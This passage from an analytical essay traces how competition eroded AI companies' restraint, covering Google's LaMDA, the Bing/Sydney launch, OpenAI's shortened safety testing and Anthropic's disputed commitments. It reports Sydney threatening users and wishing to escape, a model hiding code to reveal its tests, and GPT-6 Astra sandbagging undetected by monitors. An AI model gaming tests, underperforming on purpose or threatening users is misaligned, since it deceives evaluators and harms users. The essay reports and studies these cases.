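The same pressure made Google more secretive. Dean had long run his department like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, he told them to hold back papers until Google had turned the findings into products. Two people at the meeting told The Washington Post that Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its work. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google had published in 2017.

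Dean gave a competitive reason for withholding research, so this was not restraint in the sense of holding something back because of its risks. To its credit, Google did not present the secrecy to its own staff as caution. OpenAI was also publishing less by then, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a safety reason, arguing that sharing such research was unwise because the technology would become so powerful. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported both policies together.

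Many employees welcomed the change, hoping it would help Google catch up. Others feared that managers would use the extra approvals to suppress awkward findings, such as Gebru's, and some researchers left because of the limits. Google kept the limits after the emergency passed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher at the company could not imagine it publishing the transformer work today.

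### Pichai's account in 2026

Pichai returned to the subject in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT and said that the version he saw was much more toxic: "We couldn't have possibly put it out at that time." Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards the kind they prefer. Pichai added that Google's history in search had perhaps given it a higher bar for quality.

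The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents the delay as a choice Google made for safety. But Pichai also said that Google had been working out how to release LaMDA, and that there was perhaps "a signal we were missing". He thought OpenAI had been lucky to see how fast models were improving at writing code, where the jumps from one model to the next were easier to notice. By this account, part of the delay came from failing to see the product's value rather than from restraint.

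The missing training is also ambiguous evidence of restraint. If Google could not make LaMDA fit for the public, it was not holding back a usable product. But Google had the money, the chips and many of the world's best researchers, and its LaMDA team was already using human labels to filter out unsafe answers. Google could probably have finished the training sooner if its leaders had wanted to launch, so the training was unfinished partly because they had decided to keep the chatbot internal.

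Former staff put more weight on competition. Nemade told Kantrowitz that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act. Nemade had left the project in 2020, so this is an informed guess. Lemoine's prediction is better evidence because he made it before Google acted. In December 2022 he told TheWrap, for *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". Google announced Bard within two months. Lemoine was wrong, however, to expect that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT.

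Pichai's explanation fits the years before ChatGPT, when Google's own researchers were publishing LaMDA's faults, but it fits early 2023 badly, because Bard was still making things up and Google's reviewers still thought it could cause harm. The bigger change was that Google now had more to lose by waiting. TheWrap had pointed out in December that ChatGPT also made a launch less risky for Google, since OpenAI would take the first round of criticism and its users would learn to distrust what chatbots told them. Keeping LaMDA private also protected fewer people once millions were already using ChatGPT, which is a respectable safety argument, much like the one OpenAI made for releasing GPT-2 in full after others had copied it. But Google could reach billions of people, many of whom had never tried a chatbot and trusted whatever Google told them.

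How much difference ChatGPT made depends on what Google would have done without it. Pichai guessed that Google might otherwise have released its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". If he meant nine months after ChatGPT, the competition brought Bard's opening forward by about five months. If Nemade is right, it brought the launch forward by years. The slides from December 2022 lend some support to Pichai's guess, because they include a third version of AI Test Kitchen planned for May 2023, which suggests that Google was slowly widening access. But AI Test Kitchen offered structured demonstrations and was still far from a chatbot that anyone could ask anything.

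## Microsoft's launch of the Bing chatbot

Microsoft presented its own chatbot on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced Bard. The chatbot was built into Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could summarise search results, answer follow-up questions and write poems, jokes and letters. Business Insider reported that Microsoft advertised it as "more powerful" than ChatGPT. Microsoft did not say at first which model the chatbot used, but that April it named GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, among the technologies behind the new Bing (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI was still working on GPT-4 in February and released it on 14 March, after months of testing, so Bing's first users were talking to an early version five weeks before OpenAI offered the model to its own customers.

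Microsoft showed some caution by starting with a limited group of users and admitting more over time, much as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. But it moved quickly, despite earlier complaints from its own test users and, reportedly, against OpenAI's advice.

### Why Microsoft had less to lose than Google

Bing was a distant second to Google in search, as Fortune (2023) noted. Chatbots put Google's advertising income at risk but gave Microsoft a chance to win over some of Google's users. Nieva, Konrad and Cai, writing in Forbes that week, compared Google's position to the "innovator's dilemma", a theory that big companies lose ground because they favour their existing products over technologies that might replace them. They also pointed out that OpenAI stood to gain valuable training data from people's use of Bing and of Microsoft's web browser.

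Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, openly wanted to provoke Google. "The race starts today," Nadella said at the launch, promising that Microsoft would "move fast". In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), Nadella called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance", adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Nadella was trying to make a rival hurry, whereas companies that drop a precaution usually say that a rival left them no choice. Some of this was salesmanship, since a race with Google was more newsworthy than an update to Bing.

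Microsoft also had a reputation to protect, and its 2016 chatbot, Tay, had already damaged it. But Fortune suggested that the failure may have helped Microsoft get ahead.

ChatGPT's success probably affected the timing of Microsoft's launch more than the decision to launch. According to The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. The two companies were partners, but their sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers.

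### Complaints from test users in India

By November 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney on users in India. On 23 November, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of Sydney's replies on Microsoft's support forum, including one that read "you are irrelevant and doomed".

Few people noticed the post until February, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to complaints from the Indian tests, as Futurism reported. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but found that they resembled what Bing's new users were seeing. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* argued that the early complaints raised doubts about whether it was ethical to release the chatbot so soon.

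Microsoft responded that it had tested the system carefully. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in a blog post that researchers, policy experts and engineers had "joined forces to study the potential harms of the technology" and had built new ways to measure and reduce them. Semafor, which presented this statement alongside the testers' reports, acknowledged that Microsoft had long been a leader in AI safety and ethics and had published 27 pages in 2022 on how it would apply its principles to its products. But Semafor said Microsoft was falling short of one of those principles, transparency, by not sharing basic information.

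Smith's statement and the complaints can both be true, because a company can measure many kinds of harm and still miss one, or wrongly think it has fixed a fault. The forum post was on Microsoft's own website 11 weeks before the launch, but that doesn't prove that the people who approved the launch knew about the problem.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to slow down. It cited unnamed people who said OpenAI's team had warned of the risks of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further, and had said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* and many other articles repeated the story, but they rely on the same unnamed people and so add no independent evidence.

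OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for its advice, because a slower Bing launch would have left ChatGPT with one fewer competitor. But OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, and users later found the faults it had reportedly described. The account of the warning was given months later and may make it sound more precise than it was, but it fits OpenAI's decision to keep withholding GPT-4 from its own customers at the time.

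Three weeks after the launch, Fortune (2023) asked why Microsoft had not used a smaller and better-behaved model. Earlier research at OpenAI had found that people often preferred the answers of smaller models trained on better data, even when larger models scored higher on standard tests. ChatGPT also behaved much better than Bing. Fortune also asked why OpenAI might have encouraged Microsoft to use the more powerful system. Such encouragement would be hard to reconcile with the Journal's later account of OpenAI as cautious. Microsoft may have chosen the larger model for marketing reasons, since it could hardly have advertised Bing as more powerful than ChatGPT with a smaller one.

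OpenAI wanted to wait, but Microsoft had access to GPT-4 through their partnership, saw an opening in search, and launched. Microsoft had never publicly promised to hold a chatbot back, so this case differs from those in which a company abandoned its own precaution. Microsoft also didn't need to build its own model, as other groups had to before they could undermine OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

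### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies did have a formal way to settle such questions. In 2021 they had set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews a model before its first release or use in a product if its capabilities pass certain thresholds. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) presents the board as a voluntary measure, well ahead of any regulation, and lists GPT-4 among the models the board has reviewed.

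Former OpenAI insiders have since described a test that bypassed the board. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, helped organise an open letter on employees' right to raise concerns about risk. He told The New York Times that some OpenAI staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) said this was his only specific complaint in the article, but added that agreements with OpenAI stopped employees from saying more.

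*The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives a more detailed version. According to Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), the book says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, the first time anyone had deployed the model outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI's independent directors found out informally. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, says that the joint safety committee had not approved the test and that Altman did not tell the directors about it. Altman had also told them in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

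The unapproved test in India probably took place. Hagey's and Kokotajlo's accounts agree on the main point, and the forum post shows that Microsoft was testing some version of Sydney there at about the right time. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't rule out an unapproved test, because the board could have reviewed the model after the test and before the February launch. However, Hagey's sources may have held grudges against Altman, since some of the directors who had lost trust in him voted to fire him in November 2023 and then lost their own seats when he returned. Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues believed, perhaps from the same sources.

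If it did, Microsoft ignored a procedure it had helped design, which is more serious than declining a partner's advice. A joint review works only if each company submits its tests before running them. The story also implicates OpenAI. Its directors were supposed to oversee safety, and by Hagey's account the company's chief executive kept them uninformed.

### Long conversations with Sydney

Within days of the launch, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot argued with, insulted or threatened them. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, it replied that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It told a Digital Trends reporter "I want to be human", then said it wanted emotions, thoughts and dreams.

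Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the best-known conversation with the chatbot. It said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with Roose. It also insisted that he was not happily married. The newspaper ran the story on its front page, and Fortune wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI "raced to reassure the public". Microsoft declined to comment further to the Associated Press. The AP reporter then asked Bing, which responded, in a passage Willison quoted, that it was "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot".

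On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five user messages, each with one reply. It also capped the number of these exchanges per day.

The limit worked because a language model produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Microsoft's instructions, which described a helpful search assistant, came at the beginning. In a short, ordinary exchange, those instructions and the user's question made up nearly all of the text, so a helpful answer was the most likely continuation. After an hour of questions about secret wishes and resentments, most of the text read like a drama about a trapped machine, and each strange reply made another more likely. Starting a new conversation after five turns cleared the text before this drift could build up. Further training can teach a model to keep to its role even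 in long conversations like these, which may be part of what OpenAI meant when it said GPT-4 needed more training.

The cap was a crude remedy that left the model unchanged and made the chatbot less useful to people with long questions. Microsoft later raised the limits, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*. By the summer, Digital Trends judged the chatbot "in a much better place" than in February. If longer conversations went wrong less often, Microsoft had probably improved the system as well as restricting it.

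Microsoft needed only days to introduce the cap on turns, so it could almost certainly have launched with one. This makes the neglect of the Indian complaints harder to excuse. Microsoft might have lost its opening against Google if it had delayed for months to retrain the model, but it would have given up very little by limiting turns.

### What Microsoft gained

For a few days Microsoft had the attention it wanted, and Google's error in promoting Bard made Microsoft look better by comparison. But the launch did little for Bing. In October 2023 Nadella testified in the American government's antitrust case over Google's dominance of search. He denied that AI had dramatically changed Bing's market share, and said that downloads of the new Bing app were not "something you write home about" (Fortune, 2023). Oreskovic's *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (2023) contrasted this testimony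 with his triumphant tone eight months earlier. Nadella now explained the challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

Nadella had a reason to play down Bing's progress in court. Google was arguing that chatbots had made search more competitive, while Microsoft stood to benefit if the judge found Google too strong for anyone to challenge. But Nadella was under oath, and the firms that measure web traffic would probably have noticed a large shift in market share. In August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Paul Thurrott, who writes about Microsoft, had suspected that the company rushed the chatbot out to draw more people to its ad-funded search engine (Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*). If that was the aim, the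 rush had achieved little by the time Nadella testified.

Microsoft did learn how its chatbot behaved with a large and inventive public. The Decoder found that the launch contradicted Microsoft's own rules for responsible AI, but also suggested in its defence that large AI models might do society good only if companies develop them together with society. The argument has some merit, since few laboratory testers would have spent an evening asking a search engine about its hidden desires. But Microsoft had already tried the chatbot on members of the public in India, and had apparently made poor use of what they reported.

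The documented harm to users was slight. People got wrong answers and some had disturbing conversations, but the episode is remembered mostly as an embarrassment. Platformer wrote in 2024 that the harms of large language models over the previous year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying".

The launch may have done more damage by adding to the pressure on Google, which opened Bard six weeks later. Microsoft is only partly to blame for that, because Google had begun lowering its standards in response to ChatGPT two months before the Bing launch.

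## OpenAI's shrinking safety tests and its clause on rivals

OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 when Microsoft put an early version of it into Bing. The time a company spends testing a finished model before releasing it is one of the few forms of restraint that outsiders can measure. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4, but gave testers a week or less for some later models.

### ChatGPT in 13 days, GPT-4 in six months

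OpenAI launched ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4. According to The New York Times in February 2023, staff preparing GPT-4 were told in mid-November 2022 to quickly release a chatbot based on an older model first. Some executives feared that another company would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought that seeing how people used their own chatbot would help them improve GPT-4. ChatGPT went online 13 days after staff were told. The Atlantic reported that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had circulated at OpenAI that autumn. Anthropic did have one but was holding it back, so OpenAI may have hurried to beat a launch that wasn't imminent.

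OpenAI seems to have set ChatGPT's launch date out of fear of competition, although no rival had yet launched anything. It is less clear that OpenAI gave up a precaution. ChatGPT ran on a model closely related to ones OpenAI already sold to software developers, so there was less new to test, and hardly anyone at the company foresaw the reaction. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, while the highest guess in a staff betting pool, according to The Atlantic, had been 100,000 in the first week.

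OpenAI tested GPT-4 for much longer, six months according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published testing times with the help of Anthropic's Claude and spot-checked the results. By that account, OpenAI began in August 2022 to recruit outside experts to probe and attack GPT-4, seven months before its release on 14 March 2023. OpenAI could take its time because ChatGPT had made it the best-known AI company in the world and no competitor was offering a model as good as GPT-4.

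### From months to days

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for employees.

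The Wall Street Journal reported two months later that the safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, and that executives wanted it out before Google's conference. If so, OpenAI limited its safety testing to fit a rival's schedule. The Journal also reported that a further analysis, finished after the launch, found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", within its limit for release.

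Outside experts began attacking versions of GPT-4o in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued until late June, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that miclchen quotes. But much of that work was on unfinished versions. The hurried week of tests mattered more to the launch decision because OpenAI relied on those tests to judge whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

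In April 2025 eight people told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's models, down from months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's report, also describes the tests as less thorough, with fewer people and resources. City AM quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM both linked the cuts to competition, but they repeated the Financial Times's report without adding evidence.

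Published testing times only partly support the report. The figures below come from miclchen's list, except for the last, which comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI models can work on their own.

| Model | Released | Outside testers' time before release |
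|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruiting began about 7 months before; length of access unpublished |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 3 weeks (15 days in OpenAI's account) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks |
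| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio: 18 days from access to final report |

Testing times fell steeply after the first two models and have since ranged from one to three weeks, with no clear trend. METR had what it called "only three weeks" to test o3, which OpenAI released five days after the Financial Times published its story, so the "days" in that story can't have applied to every tester. The list is biased because it leaves out models with no published testing time. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch may also do much less than seven days' work on it.

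Other labs' models get short tests too. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such tests. Of the OpenAI models in the table that have been released since then, only GPT-5 comes close, as METR first received it four weeks before release. A race to the bottom would produce short tests at every leading lab, but so would the discovery of faster ways to test.

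### OpenAI's case for faster tests

OpenAI says it has found faster ways to test. Asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, published four days after the story appeared. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up.

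OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides safety tests into two kinds. Before release, every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests where a score above a preset level suggests a dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", in which human experts attack the model, scientists run laboratory studies or outside evaluators examine it. Deep dives take longer, and the committee can skip them if the automated scores stay below the preset levels.

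OpenAI's argument has some merit. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for every new version, and a small update needs less scrutiny than a new generation. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a quick test can catch. Four days after getting access, SecureBio reported preliminary findings on an early version with its outer filters switched off. The model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks DNA suppliers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, and SecureBio confirmed before the release that it refused every request. With all safeguards on, the model had refused them throughout.

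But SecureBio already knew what to look for. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, and a fixed set of questions might not have found them sooner. OpenAI itself treats the results of any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Models have also learned to cheat on automated tests. When METR (2026) gave software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, which evaluators must first detect. OpenAI gave METR good access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without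 safeguards, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

Haste does the most damage at the end of safety testing, because a company that fixes a fault just before launch leaves nobody time to check the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had a week with the updated versions before it delivered its final report.

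Automation therefore explains why routine tests need less time than they did in 2022, but it doesn't address the complaint that leaders set GPT-4o's release date before they had the test results.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

The same framework contains a rival clause, which lets OpenAI change its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. High capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability could create a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

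OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles its case for publishing GPT-2 in full once others had copied it. An open rule with conditions is also better than a quiet retreat. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. It mentioned Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, in connection with the criticism.

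The condition on overall risk is the weakest, because it becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. If one company has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model adds less to the danger, though it could still add a good deal if the second company has many more users. OpenAI does promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but this means the least careful developer sets the minimum standard. OpenAI's leaders make the final judgement with oversight from a board committee, and they don't need any outsider's agreement.

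A less noticed passage may matter more than the clause on rivals. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical but not hostile review, found the new version clearer than the old one. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

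Other companies have similar wording. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it may not count dangers that a competitor's model already poses. Anthropic has also attached conditions about competitors to its commitments.

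OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause on rivals. The obvious occasion was GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical capability, but its announcements about Astra describe extra safeguards and no relaxation. The clause was still in place in August 2026, when OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. This one has no clause on rivals. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and under it OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A company may find it harder to relax commitments made to a regulator than voluntary ones.

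### The code red and the models of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own. In a memo reported by The Wall Street Journal, he told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. To make room, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, which prepares a daily briefing for each user. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

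The projects that OpenAI is known to have postponed were commercial. No evidence like the slides from Google's code red has emerged to show that OpenAI also loosened its safety reviews. That is only mildly reassuring, since miclchen's list doesn't include a testing time for GPT-5.2, and ten days is little time to act on a bad test result.

OpenAI waited longer to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it released the model 27 days later. In between, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Competition had not eased, but OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards,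 and the attack on Hugging Face was recent.

Some safety testing now happens earlier, so release dates do not reveal it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, which Astra models had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use them widely to write code. OpenAI also reported that when researchers told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, which makes all such tests harder to trust.

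The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

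## The dispute over whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

The terms of Anthropic's early restraint are harder to establish than those of OpenAI's clause about rivals, which is in writing. At least two people recall Dario Amodei telling them in private that Anthropic would not launch models that pushed the frontier. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors on most standard tests. Some of its supporters concluded that it had broken a promise, while others replied that it had never made one.

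### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Anthropic was a start-up of roughly 50 people when it trained its first Claude. Its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dates the training to the spring of 2022. According to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided that summer not to release the model, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's launch and the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

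Anthropic published its strategy statement six days before it released Claude, and the statement is the written explanation closest to the decision. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and had since begun to deploy it because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

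Amodei's later explanations put more weight on rivals. Perrigo reports that he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei suspected he had been right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release its model once another company had started the race. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

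The 2023 statement already contains the main idea, although the explicit talk of an arms race dates from after ChatGPT and reflects well on the chief executive who recalls it. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Some of the delay may have had practical causes, since such a small company also had to turn a research model into a product.

Amodei says Anthropic waited for someone else to go first and then followed. Some outsiders came to believe this was a standing policy, but Amodei called the 2022 situation a "one-time overhang", which makes the wait sound more like a single decision.

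### What people remember being told

Several of Anthropic's first employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. For people worried about those risks, the decision to help a new AI company depended in large part on whether it would speed up the race.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. During the argument over Claude 3, it emerged that he had understood the company to be committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". He had said this in a comment that was later taken down, but people who had seen it passed it on. The comment was his own recollection of what Amodei told him privately, and it is unclear when they spoke.

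Moskovitz's comment prompted Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on how AI improves with scale, to describe a long talk with Amodei that took place in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. As Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research but would give customers only "second-best" ones, waiting for another company to release a stronger model before catching up. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

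Gwern's account is better evidence than Moskovitz's because it has a date and describes a policy in some detail. But Gwern published it more than a year after the conversation, and after Moskovitz had spoken, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

The remaining testimony is mostly second-hand. In early 2023 a participant in an online forum on AI safety reported that an Anthropic employee had said the company wanted to be near the front of the field, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front. Others said they had heard people at or close to Anthropic promise not to advance the state of the art. In 2025 a critic of the company reported that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh had been an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

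One researcher who studied Anthropic's strategy before joining the company remembered never getting the impression that it would stay behind the frontier. The strategy had seemed vaguer, a plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work.

### What Anthropic told investors and interviewers

In 2023, however, Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* excerpts a TechCrunch report on the pitch, based on leaked company documents. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars on the model, provisionally called Claude-Next, within 18 months. It hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It also predicted that the companies with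 the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

When Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, it said publicly that the money would help it build infrastructure for experiments on the safety of large models. Some of the difference between that announcement and the later sales pitch probably comes from the audience, since the pitch was private. The release of ChatGPT between the two may also explain some of it.

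Critics asked how Anthropic could tell investors that it hoped for an unbeatable lead and tell Moskovitz that it would avoid a meaningful one. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can train the best model without selling it. In Gwern's account, two leading labs might share the market while everyone else gave up, because either lab could ruin a newcomer by releasing improvements it had held back. Others suggested that "anyone" meant new entrants and not OpenAI. Both readings are possible, but it is hard to imagine investors putting in billions of dollars after hearing that the company had committed never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

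Amodei's public interviews fall somewhere in between. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations were building, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration that began late in 2022, but that once the ecosystem had changed, the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". Neither remark is a promise to stay behind. The second is the best evidence that competition changed what Anthropic did, because Amodei placed the change after ChatGPT and Google's response to it.

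### Claude 3 and its test scores

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, the largest called Opus. In the announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic claimed that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and described Opus as leading the frontier of general intelligence. It said it wanted to be at the frontier because of its hypothesis that this was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

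In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison called the launch "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 since its release, though he noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself. The scores below come from *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical document for the launch. The testing methods differed slightly between the two models.

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
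|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| Harder mathematics problems (MATH) | 52.9% | 61% |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | 67.0% | 84.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 35.7% | 50.4% |
| American law school admission test | 163 | 161 |

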